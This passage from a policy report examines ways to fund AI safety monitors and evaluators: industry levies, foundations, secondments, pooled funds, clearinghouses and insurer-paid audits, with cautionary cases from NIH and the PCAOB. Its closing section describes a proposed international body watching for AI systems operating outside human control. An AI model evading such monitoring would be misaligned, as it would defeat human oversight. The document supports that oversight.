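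If Ofcom collects too much or too little, it carries the difference into the next year's calculation. According to *Duties of providers of regulated services*, the act also requires Ofcom to publish a yearly statement of the fees it has received, the fees it is still owed and the cost of its online safety work. Companies can therefore check whether Ofcom is overcharging them as a group, and the public can see how much the industry pays.

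The first round was laborious, and Ofcom had to send some companies formal demands for information because it could not understand their returns. It found that some had not supplied the evidence or information its guidance recommends. Companies with several services have to divide their revenue between the regulated and unregulated parts and justify the method. Part of the income from an unregulated service may count if the company could not have earned it without the regulated one. An AI levy based only on AI revenue would make dividing revenue even harder, because a company could argue for years about how much of its advertising income depends on a language model.

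The act dates from 2023, so three years passed before any invoices went out. Ofcom relied on other income in the meantime. Its *Section 400 Accounts 2025-2026* show that it retained £155.1 million from sources such as radio spectrum licenses, mainly to pay for managing the spectrum and for online safety work before the fees began. An AI monitor without such a source would need taxpayer funding while the government set up the levy.

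### New York's AI office

New York has enacted a charge on AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The bill, S 8828 (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026), creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them.

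Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large frontier developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares" to cover the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold must still report serious safety incidents, but they don't pay the charge.

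The charging clause divides the cost "pro rata", meaning in proportion, but it does not specify in proportion to what, and it contains no cap. The state could charge by revenue, by number of models or equally per company. If it used the same total revenue that determines which companies belong to the class, it would avoid Ofcom's arguments about which income counts. But a conglomerate with a small AI division would then be charged partly on unrelated sales.

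The levy may not pay for much measurement either. Most of the office's duties involve receiving and reviewing documents. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must also send summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. From 2028 the office will write a yearly report. The charge covers the cost of "administering the obligations imposed by this article", which would be hard to interpret as including a laboratory that runs its own tests. New York has shown that a legislature can make AI developers pay for oversight, but the state would probably have to amend the act to make them pay for independent testing.

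The act allows penalties for paying late. Pozza and colleagues put the penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. The ban on operating without paying is the stronger sanction.

### Dividing $84 million among three companies

Suppose a government wants to raise $84 million a year for monitoring, about three times the administration's 2027 request for CAISSI. Three developers are large enough to pay, with revenues of $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. The government would use Ofcom's method and divide $84 million by the combined revenue of $50 billion, which gives a rate of 0.168%. The table compares the resulting bills with those under an equal split and under a cap of 0.05% of revenue.

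| Company | Revenue | Share by revenue | Equal split | Capped at 0.05% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 billion | $50.4 million | $28 million | $15 million |
| B | $15 billion | $25.2 million | $28 million | $7.5 million |
| C | $5 billion | $8.4 million | $28 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | $50 billion | $84 million | $84 million | $25 million |

The equal split is the simplest to administer but is unfair, because Company C would pay 0.56% of its revenue and Company A only 0.093%. Splitting the cost by revenue would charge every company the same rate. That rate is several times Ofcom's early estimate, partly because only three companies would cover the whole cost. Even so, each would pay only $1.68 per $1,000 of revenue.

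The cap fails on revenue adequacy because it leaves the monitor $59 million short. A 0.05% cap would allow the full amount only if the companies' combined revenues reached $168 billion. A 0.2% cap would let the government collect up to $100 million, which is enough to cover this bill in full, and would still protect the companies against a much larger one.

A cap based on profit would do even more damage. If Company A made a profit of $6 billion, Company B broke even and Company C lost money, a cap of 0.05% of net income would raise $3 million from A and nothing from the others. Without a cap, dividing the $84 million cost by net income would leave A paying all of it. A could afford that, since it would be 1.4% of its profit, but it would be the monitor's only source of money.

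In the same example, if all three companies doubled their revenue, a cost-recovery levy would still raise $84 million, and the rate would fall to 0.084%. A levy fixed at 0.168% would raise $168 million, whether or not the monitor had a use for the money. If revenues halved, the fixed rate would raise only $42 million, possibly while developers were cutting their own safety teams. Cost recovery is safer for a body with permanent staff, as long as someone other than the companies decides what the costs should be.

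### Objections from small companies and large ones

A charge on developers can protect the companies that already dominate the market. Company A can pay a $50 million bill and employ accountants to calculate it, while a start-up training its first large model may have almost no revenue and little spare cash. Supporters reply that a levy can exempt small companies, and New York, Ofcom and the EU all limit their charges to large companies or services. But with a sharp threshold, a small rise in revenue can trigger a large bill. At a rate of 0.168% and a threshold of $500 million, a company whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would owe about $840,000. Exempting the first $500 million of every company's revenue would remove this jump, and in the example would raise the rate only to 0.173%.

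An exempt company can still release a dangerous model. A levy can handle this better than a fee, because the monitor can use money from large developers to test a start-up's model without billing the start-up. Large developers might reasonably complain that they are paying to test their competitors, and the principle that those who create the risk should pay gives them some support. The best answer is probably that collecting from very small companies would raise little and might discourage them from cooperating.

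Dependence on one large payer is harder to deal with. In the example, Company A would supply 60% of the monitor's budget. If Company A left the market, B and C would have to pay $63 million and $21 million to keep the budget at $84 million, and their rate would rise from 0.168% to 0.42%. The monitor's managers would know this even if no one at Company A mentioned it.

American bank supervisors have faced a similar problem. A bank can choose between a federal and a state charter, so it can leave the comptroller's office for another supervisor and take its payments with it. Officials there told GAO that their reserve helps them stay independent of the banks by keeping the office's income stable if one leaves. In the AI example, a reserve covering six months of Company A's payments would need $25.2 million. That would allow time to find other money but could not replace A's payments permanently.

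Limiting each company to 40% of the total would be of limited help, because with so few companies able to pay, any limit on the largest moves costs to the smaller ones. Companies A and B would each pay $33.6 million, leaving $16.8 million for Company C, twice its share by revenue. A pooled fund wouldn't add more payers either. Taxpayers could cover part of the budget, as they do for drug reviews, so that losing one company's payments would be less serious.

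Whether a company would leave also depends on what it would give up. A developer earning billions of dollars in the United States is unlikely to abandon the market to save $50.4 million a year. It might well stay out of a small country that charged it that much, so a small country probably has to charge a modest levy or join with other countries.

Foreign developers may be able to avoid paying and still keep their users. Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's director for online safety, told a House of Lords committee in *Online Safety Act* (2026) that recovering payments from overseas sites with no UK assets can be particularly challenging. Griffiths was discussing fines, but a regulator would face the same difficulty with an unpaid levy. A foreign company that lets anyone download its model for free may have no local revenue to charge and no local office to bill. The monitor would still want to test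 the model, and domestic developers or taxpayers would have to pay for the tests.

### Charging when testing is voluntary

Neither UK AISI nor CAISSI has the power to impose a levy, so both would need new legislation. The US Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 already lets federal agencies charge for a service or thing of value they provide. CAISSI could perhaps use it to bill a developer that asked for an evaluation, but not one that declined, so refusing would be cheaper than cooperating. CAISSI would also need separate authority to keep and spend the money.

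Supporters of a levy reply that payment can be compulsory even where testing is not. New York charges companies that operate there as large developers, and a national law could do the same without letting the monitor demand a model. Developers would then save nothing by refusing a test. They might even be more willing to agree to one because they had already paid for it, though they would not have to grant early access.

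A levy could also make developers less willing to cooperate voluntarily. The current American bills present CAISSI as a technical partner without regulatory powers, which helps explain why both parties and some software companies can support it. Developers that now share unreleased models with the center might become warier if it could also charge them. Legislators could limit that risk by having another part of government collect the money.

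## The case for gifts, partnerships and borrowed staff

A levy needs a new law, and Ofcom took three years to start issuing invoices under one. Outside help can arrive much sooner, because a donor or company can offer it as soon as a monitor has the authority to accept it. Supporters usually want outside help to supplement tax funding by covering what government buys slowly or cannot buy at all, chiefly specialist staff and unreleased models.

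Many of the people who know how to get the best performance out of a new model work for the companies that build them, and federal pay makes them hard to recruit. The Institute for Progress based its estimate of the US center's costs on a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, or about $350,000 a year with overheads. The think tank expects senior researchers and team leaders to need more than the scale allows, which NIST can pay only through special hiring authorities.

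Purchasing is slow too. An agency that wants computing time normally has to write a specification, invite bids and deal with any protest from losing bidders, whereas a cloud company can give it credits in an afternoon. Even with faster purchasing, a monitor could not buy a model that its developer has not started selling.

### The proposed NIST Foundation

Congress has created nonprofit foundations to support several science agencies, including the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but NIST has none. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Jay Obernolte proposed one in 2024 in a bill described in House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act*. Stevens argued that recent budgets had not fully funded NIST's work, according to MeriTalk's *House bill to establish foundation to support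 NIST partnerships*. Supporters reintroduced the bill in both chambers in April 2025, as reported in FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*, and in 2026 the Institute for Progress was still urging Congress to pass it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025) would set up a Foundation for Standards and Metrology outside the federal government. The foundation could accept money or property, and the bill excludes no class of donor, so a developer whose models the US center tests could contribute. NIST could give the foundation between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, but the foundation would have to plan to support itself within five years, which would make it depend mostly on donors.

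The money could pay for studies, benchmarks, better research facilities and work on international standards. The foundation could also pay stipends, health insurance and housing for "NIST associates", meaning guest researchers and others who work with NIST without being its employees. The US center could therefore host a visiting specialist on a fellowship outside the federal pay scale. The bill does not mention topping up the salaries of NIST's own staff, although the foundation could transfer money to NIST, which would have to spend it under the usual federal research rules. The Institute for Progress sees the foundation as a way to fund fellowships and partnerships, and says the center would still need appropriations for its core work.

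Several safeguards concern who runs the foundation. The Commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, would appoint the first eleven voting members of the board, if possible from a list drawn up with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. After that, the board would fill its own vacancies. Commerce Department employees could not vote, and nobody at the foundation could have administrative control over a federal employee. Board members and staff would have to stay out of any decision that would directly or predictably affect their own finances, a relative's, or those of a company in which either has an interest, including one with which they are negotiating a job.

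As further safeguards, the foundation would have to publish a yearly report naming its donors and any restrictions they put on their money, although the first could come as late as 18 months after the foundation opened. It would also need an annual audit, and the head of GAO would evaluate it within five years. The board would have to adopt "appropriate limits" on donors' ability to choose how the foundation uses their gifts or who receives them.

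The bill leaves those limits to the board. It does not cap the size of a gift or stop a developer from giving while NIST is testing its model. The conflict rule would make a board member who is an executive at a developer withdraw from a decision about a benchmark likely to affect the company's sales, but it does not apply to a donor without a seat. The bill also exempts the foundation from the federal law that generally makes advisory committees meet in public, so outsiders might not see the discussion that led to a gift, though they could learn who gave it.

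### Staff on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centers and certain nonprofits. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended for up to two more. The borrowed person can stay on the home organization's payroll, and the two sides negotiate how to divide the cost. If a university pays a machine-learning researcher $280,000 a year, the US center could reimburse half, or $140,000, and still have the researcher full time.

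This suits some of the center's work well. Several national laboratories that study nuclear and biological threats count as federally funded research centers, and their scientists could help design tests that computer scientists could not write alone. But the act does not cover employees of ordinary for-profit companies. An OpenAI engineer would have to resign and join the government, or first move to an eligible organization. The British government has had more freedom to plan secondments directly from companies.

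Borrowed staff are subject to the main federal conflict-of-interest laws while they work for an agency, so they cannot take part in matters that affect their regular employer's finances. Those laws are less suited to an academic whose laboratory hopes for a research grant from a developer in two years. The source of the salary can also be hard to trace. In the example, the university might cover its $140,000 from a foundation's gift, which would support a federal monitor without appearing in the monitor's budget. NIST's plans to work with the research organization RAND have already caused a dispute in Congress.

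Staff loans also end, and a specialist who spends two years building a set of tests takes much of the knowledge needed to maintain them back to the university. The center therefore needs permanent employees who can learn from borrowed staff.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI already runs a fund with outside partners, including developers. The fund, called the Alignment Project, pays researchers outside the institute to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its original backers included the developer Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's AI safety institute, British public research funders and philanthropic groups such as Schmidt Sciences.

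Amazon contributed up to £5 million in credits for its cloud computing service. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when new contributions of £12 million brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the whole fund. The government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives no separate figure for Microsoft or Anthropic.

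The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from researchers, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI researchers helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals but did not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions. A selection board then made the funding decisions, under the process described in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

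That process keeps the people who coach an applicant out of the decision, but not the funders. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. A developer could use this to favor research that helps its products, or just to avoid paying for work it considers weak. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant does not influence selection and only increases the number of already vetted projects the fund can support. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's money. The fund would have a much stronger claim to independence if it applied OpenAI's approach to every company.

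Funders may also affect what the public learns. The FAQ for applicants says that any publication restrictions will depend on the project and its funding source, and advises researchers to check with the funder before releasing results. For-profit applicants may receive venture capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant, so some funders could have a financial interest in the work.

Conflicts of interest can arise even when no AI developer is involved. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who sits on the project's advisory board. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing grants. It also says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment. In a field this small, a fund that excluded everyone connected to an adviser would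 lose some of its best applicants or advisers.

The fund pays for research by outsiders, not for UK AISI's tests of particular models, so OpenAI's £5.6 million does not make the institute's testing budget depend on OpenAI. But the company is a partner in one of the institute's main programs and also a developer whose models the institute examines, and managers might hesitate to upset a partner just before asking it to renew its funding. Separating the staff who raise money from the staff who publish test results would reduce that risk.

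The project also shows that a program of this kind can change course quickly. In February 2026 UK AISI said applications for the next round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's website for the program, *The Alignment Project*, now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The website gives no reason, so the change is not evidence that donors withdrew. But researchers who had planned around the summer round would have had to look elsewhere for funding.

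### When developers supply the model

Computing credits and model access are both in-kind support, but they create different kinds of dependence. A monitor that loses its credits can buy computing time from another company. The Institute for Progress budgets computing at 8% of the center's staff and overhead costs, so a well-funded center could manage the loss of all its free computing. A monitor can also replace credits for running a developer's released models by paying the same price as any other customer.

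Only a developer can supply its unreleased models. UK AISI lists "priority access to top models" among the reasons to work there, along with its funding and computing resources.

Suppose a developer gives a monitor two weeks with each new model before release. After the monitor publishes a harsh report about one model, the developer allows only three days with the next, explaining, perhaps truthfully, that the launch schedule is tight. The monitor has lost most of its testing time without losing any money, and it cannot prove that the report was the reason. Its managers may then soften the next report, or postpone it until they have secured access to another model. A developer can have this effect without making a threat or intending to influence the monitor.

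Developers also depend on monitors. They get free testing from specialists and can tell customers and politicians that a government laboratory examined the model. If one company cut off a monitor while its competitors continued to cooperate, people would probably ask what it was hiding. This gives the monitor some leverage, but less if several companies withdraw together or if the monitor has promised to keep its access arrangements confidential.

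A written test agreement can make withdrawal harder. It could set a minimum number of days, specify which version of the model the monitor receives and require notice before either side ends the arrangement. It could also settle what the monitor may publish. The US center signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that provided for access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements commit developers to providing access, but developers that signed voluntarily can refuse to renew them.

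Legal duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act, are firmer because they do not depend on a developer's goodwill. But the act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they help less with models that developers are still preparing to release. A law also cannot easily compel an engineer to explain which instructions make a model perform best, which developers often do when they cooperate voluntarily. A monitor probably needs both a legal right to access the model and a good working relationship with the people who built it.

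### The alcohol trial

NIH, the US government's medical research agency, stopped a trial of moderate drinking in 2018 after reviewers examined how agency officials had persuaded alcohol companies to pay for it. The money had passed through the kind of foundation the EPIC Act would create for NIST.

The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial planned to recruit 7,800 people and ask half to have about one drink a day and the other half to abstain. Researchers would compare how many in each group developed cardiovascular disease or diabetes. The trial was expected to cost around $100 million. Five companies, Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard, pledged $67.7 million through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. NIH's alcohol institute was to provide $20 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant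 process irregularities’* (2018).

Contacts with the alcohol industry began in 2013, according to PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018). Kenneth Mukamal, who later led the trial, and others gave presentations to industry representatives suggesting that the trial would find health benefits from moderate drinking. At least one NIH official then told the companies that the research could not go ahead without them, according to Gizmodo's summary of *New York Times* reporting. Officials also told executives that the trial could produce the evidence needed for alcohol to be "recommended as part of a healthy diet", according to *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”*.

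The foundation was supposed to keep donors from influencing the research. But officials, scientists and companies were already discussing by email what the money would fund before the foundation became involved and before NIH invited applications for the grant, MDedge reported. According to Medical Brief, senior officials at the alcohol institute kept this from the foundation's staff.

Francis Collins, NIH's director, ordered two reviews in response to concerns from leaders at NIH and the foundation and a press report in March 2018. He suspended the trial in May, and a working group presented its findings on 15 June. According to NIH's later report on its response (NIH, 2018), the group found that the early contacts called the impartiality of the planning into question. It also found that officials had worked so closely with the eventual lead investigator that they had in effect steered the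 grant to a researcher they had already chosen.

The trial would have enrolled too few people, and followed them too briefly, to establish whether moderate drinking raised the risk of cancer, so it could have found a benefit to the heart and missed that harm. *The emperor has no clothes*, a later synthesis of research on the alcohol industry, concludes that soliciting the money had biased the trial.

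Officials who wanted the companies' money had a reason to propose a study the companies would like, so the companies did not need to dictate the protocol.

The advisory committee voted unanimously to end the trial, and Collins agreed, according to Scientific American. MPR News' *NIH cancels study of possible alcohol effects* (2018) reported that Collins doubted the results could be credible enough to influence anyone's decisions, and that the alcohol institute's director called the trial "irrevocably damaged". The trial had enrolled only 105 people, according to Healio's *NIH ends funding for study of moderate alcohol consumption, CV health* (2018), and had spent $11.8 million of the companies' money and $4 million from the alcohol institute.

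NIH already had rules against soliciting the donations, and its staff broke them. Publishing the donors' names would not have been enough either. The foundation's website listed the five companies, but the trial's website and its entry in the public registry of clinical trials did not.

NIH responded by adding rules that apply earlier. Staff who propose a partnership must now describe their previous contacts with possible donors. NIH also said that it must make the final decisions on a trial's design and analysis, that outside scientists should not help write grant announcements they may later answer, and that officials should present planned announcements at a public meeting. It would weigh the donor's mission, the size of the gift and any expectation of a favor in return. It also planned to keep a central record of partnerships that one part of NIH had declined over concerns about reputation,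 so that a rejected donor could not quietly approach another part.

The public meeting would probably have done the most to prevent what happened. A form that asks about earlier contacts depends on honest answers, and these officials had been hiding their contacts. At a public meeting, an independent epidemiologist could have pointed out that the trial was too short to detect cancer, even if nobody knew about the emails.

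The EPIC Act would require the NIST Foundation to name its donors and disclose their restrictions, which improves on the incomplete disclosure in the alcohol case. But its conflict rules cover the foundation's board and staff, while agency employees were responsible for the worst conduct at NIH. The bill does not stop a NIST official from discussing a future test with a developer and then suggesting a gift. Congress could bar staff who design or run tests from asking for donations, and require NIST to publish the plan for a donor-funded benchmark before the foundation seeks money for it. Banning contact altogether would be unworkable, because the US center has to talk to developers to test their unreleased models.

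## The case for a separate fund that neither side controls

The officials behind the alcohol trial raised money from the companies whose product they planned to study. Under a pooled fund, an administrator independent of both industry and ministers would choose and pay the evaluators, so researchers would not have to ask companies for money. This would stop developers from rewarding lenient evaluators with repeat business and ministers from punishing harsh ones by cutting their budgets.

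Developers currently mostly choose their own outside evaluators. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. Companies also pay for evaluators' computing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran up a $400,000 bill for model use while investigating a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, and used credits that OpenAI had paid for (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

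Evaluators have asked for limits on such arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It does not rule out payment by developers. Supporters of a fund think this does not solve the main problem, because a company that dislikes a report can pay for it in full and hire another evaluator next time.

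The favorite example among supporters of a separate fund is the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies ended up giving top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

### An opt-in clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body to act as an intermediary between AI developers and auditors. Developers that joined would pay the clearinghouse a fee. It would accredit auditing firms, assign one to each developer, and use the fees to pay for the audits. It would also try to make the market viable for new firms, since assigning auditors neutrally makes little difference if only two or three are qualified.

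Garcia and Siegel Singh would have private firms do the testing partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions, including the *Slaughter* ruling, to make federal agencies less independent. But their clearinghouse would also be federal, so a president who could pressure a government laboratory could also pressure the office that accredits and assigns auditors. That pressure would be less direct, because officials would have to change a rule or a pattern of assignments instead of a single report, but it could affect every auditor at once.

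A simpler weakness of the fee is that developers can decline to pay it. In the earlier example of three companies sharing an $84 million bill, Company A's share was $50.4 million. If A stayed out, the fund would have $33.6 million and no right to audit A's models. It would save the cost of auditing A, but would still have to maintain its tests and accredit auditors with less than half the money. The developers most confident of a good result would probably join first, so the fund might learn least about the companies that most needed checking. A developer could also justify staying out by citing the auditor it had already hired under the White House agreement.

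Government could give developers a reason to join the clearinghouse. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper discussed below, recommends writing audit requirements into public procurement. If federal agencies bought AI only from developers that used the clearinghouse, opting out would cost more than the fee. That would work on a company that wants government contracts, but not on one that gives its model away.

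An earlier proposal, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), would have developers give 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to an AI Assessment Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. At annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, each leading company would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. Foundations could also contribute, and an assessor would have to rotate off a company after a set period.

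Capital spending is an awkward base for this charge. A developer that builds its own data centers would pay heavily, while one that rents computing power from a cloud company has little capital spending and could pay very little for an equally dangerous model. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. This would start the fund quickly, but it would let the companies shape the rules before the independent administrator took over.

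### A fund administrator with compulsory fees

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed design for a separate fund. It proposes a law requiring companies to pay for verification in advance, through a fund they do not govern. Independent verification organizations, which are licensed outside bodies, check whether an AI system meets set requirements. California passed a law in September 2026 to certify these organizations but does not require developers to use one. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028.

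Each company's fee would depend on the expected work, based on factors such as how many model families it has, how much they have changed and how complex they are to assess. A sliding scale would keep fees proportionate for smaller firms. The money would go to a fund administrator with its own governing structure, and nobody could divert it to other purposes. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees. An independent auditor would check the fund's accounts every year and publish the results.

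The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. The first would pay for ordinary evaluations. The second would be a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting models. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The other three would be one for shared methods and grants to new evaluators, one for public reporting, and one for running the fund. The reserve may be the most valuable. If criminals used a model in an attack that its evaluator had considered unlikely, the administrator could pay a second evaluator to check the first one's work without asking the developer for more money.

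Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject evaluators without the necessary skills or security, then compare the remaining bids on price. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A developer could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a documented conflict of interest, but could not pick a replacement.

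Suppose a developer pays $5 million into the fund for a new model and the winning bid is $3 million. The administrator might pay the evaluator $1 million when it finishes collecting data, $1 million when it delivers its evidence and $1 million for the final assessment. The developer could not stop the last payment, even if it disliked the evidence. To be paid, the evaluator would have to use certified staff, follow the approved plan and explain any changes. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate. The remaining $2 million of the developer's payment would go to the other accounts.

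Evaluators would still depend on the fund's administrator for work. If the fund were the only large buyer, an evaluator that displeased the administrator might find no other client, whereas today it can at least look for one. Published assignment rules, rotation and a budget for appeals would help, but appeals would have to be heard by someone who could rule against the administrator.

Several existing bodies use parts of this design. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and has separate committees to oversee research and to review it. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, is funded through an irrevocable trust that Meta started with $130 million, but the board still relies on Meta for future contributions. A compulsory fee would avoid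 that reliance, which is the main reason to prefer Kalkar and colleagues' fund to a voluntary one.

The fund would mainly protect private evaluators. A government monitor could come to license those evaluators, as a federal discussion draft proposed for the US center in June 2026. The center would then supervise well-financed evaluators while depending on its own annual appropriation, unless Congress let it draw on the fund.

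### Who controls the administrator

Kalkar and colleagues take much of their model from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron. Public companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB through compulsory fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The PCAOB inspects the largest auditing firms every year and others at least once every three years.

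Having its own income did not keep the board out of politics, because its leadership could be changed without cutting its budget. Senators had complained that the board had sharply reduced enforcement and weakened the standards for auditors' independence, and in June 2021 the SEC moved to replace its members, a change that Warren and Whitehouse recalled in a later letter to the board. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that the Trump administration installed new leadership in February 2026.

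In September 2026 CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raised the possibility that the SEC or the new board was diluting inspection findings. The board's 2025 inspections of the six largest networks had found deficiencies in an average of 13% of the audits reviewed, an improvement on the year before, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body. The audits may really have been better. A softer inspector would also have produced a lower figure, and the rate alone cannot distinguish between the two. (Warren and Whitehouse cited a rate of 46% for an earlier year, but that covered more than 200 firms of all sizes, so it is a poor comparison.)

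An AI fund could face the same uncertainty. If evaluators reported fewer dangerous capabilities after a new board took over, outsiders would want to know whether the models had become safer or the board had started assigning work to more lenient evaluators. The protected reserve could help if the administrator used it to repeat a random sample of tests as well as the ones that had already caused trouble.

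Distance from elected politicians can also make a regulator harder to correct. Hester Peirce (2024), an SEC commissioner, criticized the fee-funded PCAOB for rushing out new standards without enough regard for public input or economic analysis, whereas the senators had complained that it did too little. A legislature can correct an ordinary agency in the next budget, but with a separate fund it may have to amend the law, which could take years.

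Kalkar and colleagues deal with part of this by leaving lawmakers to decide which risks and uses call for testing, while the fund chooses the testers and pays them. They also want a public body to approve the fund's budget, but that body could punish an unwelcome finding by rejecting the budget. Congress could limit the danger by approving fees for several years at a time and requiring published reasons for any cut. It could also stagger board members' terms so that no president could appoint the whole board at once. These measures would slow down a hostile government, but they would also slow down a government trying to remove a board that the industry had captured.

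The public could lose out even if nobody captured the board. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". A developer that has paid its fee and passed a narrow test can advertise the result, even if the test did not cover how most customers use its product.

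### Insurers, customers and other payers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists several alternatives to payment by the audited company: payment by insurers, pools run by regulators, payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, levies across the industry, and mixtures of these. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to press for outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

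Brundage and colleagues are most interested in insurers and regulators. A developer would pay an insurer a premium, and the insurer would hire an auditor before deciding what to charge. An insurer that hired a lenient auditor would underprice the risk and lose money when something went wrong, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit, which the developer does not.

Audits funded by insurers work best for losses that an insurer expects to pay. Insurers have been asking governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has little reason to measure it. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI could cause systemic, worldwide harm, which is harder to insure than a car crash or a burst boiler. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt an insurer, a bigger one costs its owners nothing more. Insurers might therefore pay for good audits of faulty medical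 advice but neglect the risk of pandemics.

A hospital or bank that pays for an audit of the AI it uses also wants an accurate answer. But a hospital would reasonably test for errors in its own wards, and other hospitals might wait to use its results. A regulator's pool could pay for work that no single customer would order, though the regulator would control the money. An industry levy run by an industry body would prevent any one company from choosing its own auditor, but the companies would still be in charge collectively. Almost every option on the list raises the question of who appoints the administrator.

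Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these options, because there is little evidence on how they perform. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, is one of the few direct tests of changing who pays. Brundage and colleagues do say that even a small levy could support a large expansion in auditing. Their co-authors include staff at METR and Apollo Research, two evaluators that might benefit from such an expansion but would also have to accept tighter supervision.

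### Donors for a monitor outside any one government

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international body to look for signs of AI systems operating outside human control. Donors would supply most of its money, and developers would not pay it directly. The body would rely largely on public information, such as chatbot conversations that users have posted online and records of unexpected connections between computers. Governments would be awkward main funders because the body would have to examine AI in their own countries as well as abroad. A government keen to expose a foreign company's failures might be slower to fund an investigation of a leading company at home.

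Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the body would need about $50 million over its first two to three years, or roughly $17 million to $25 million a year. They see foundations already interested in AI safety as the natural funders, because these foundations can plan beyond the next election and have paid for similar technical organizations. Companies could still lend staff and provide access to models and computing power, under agreements that protect the body's freedom to publish.

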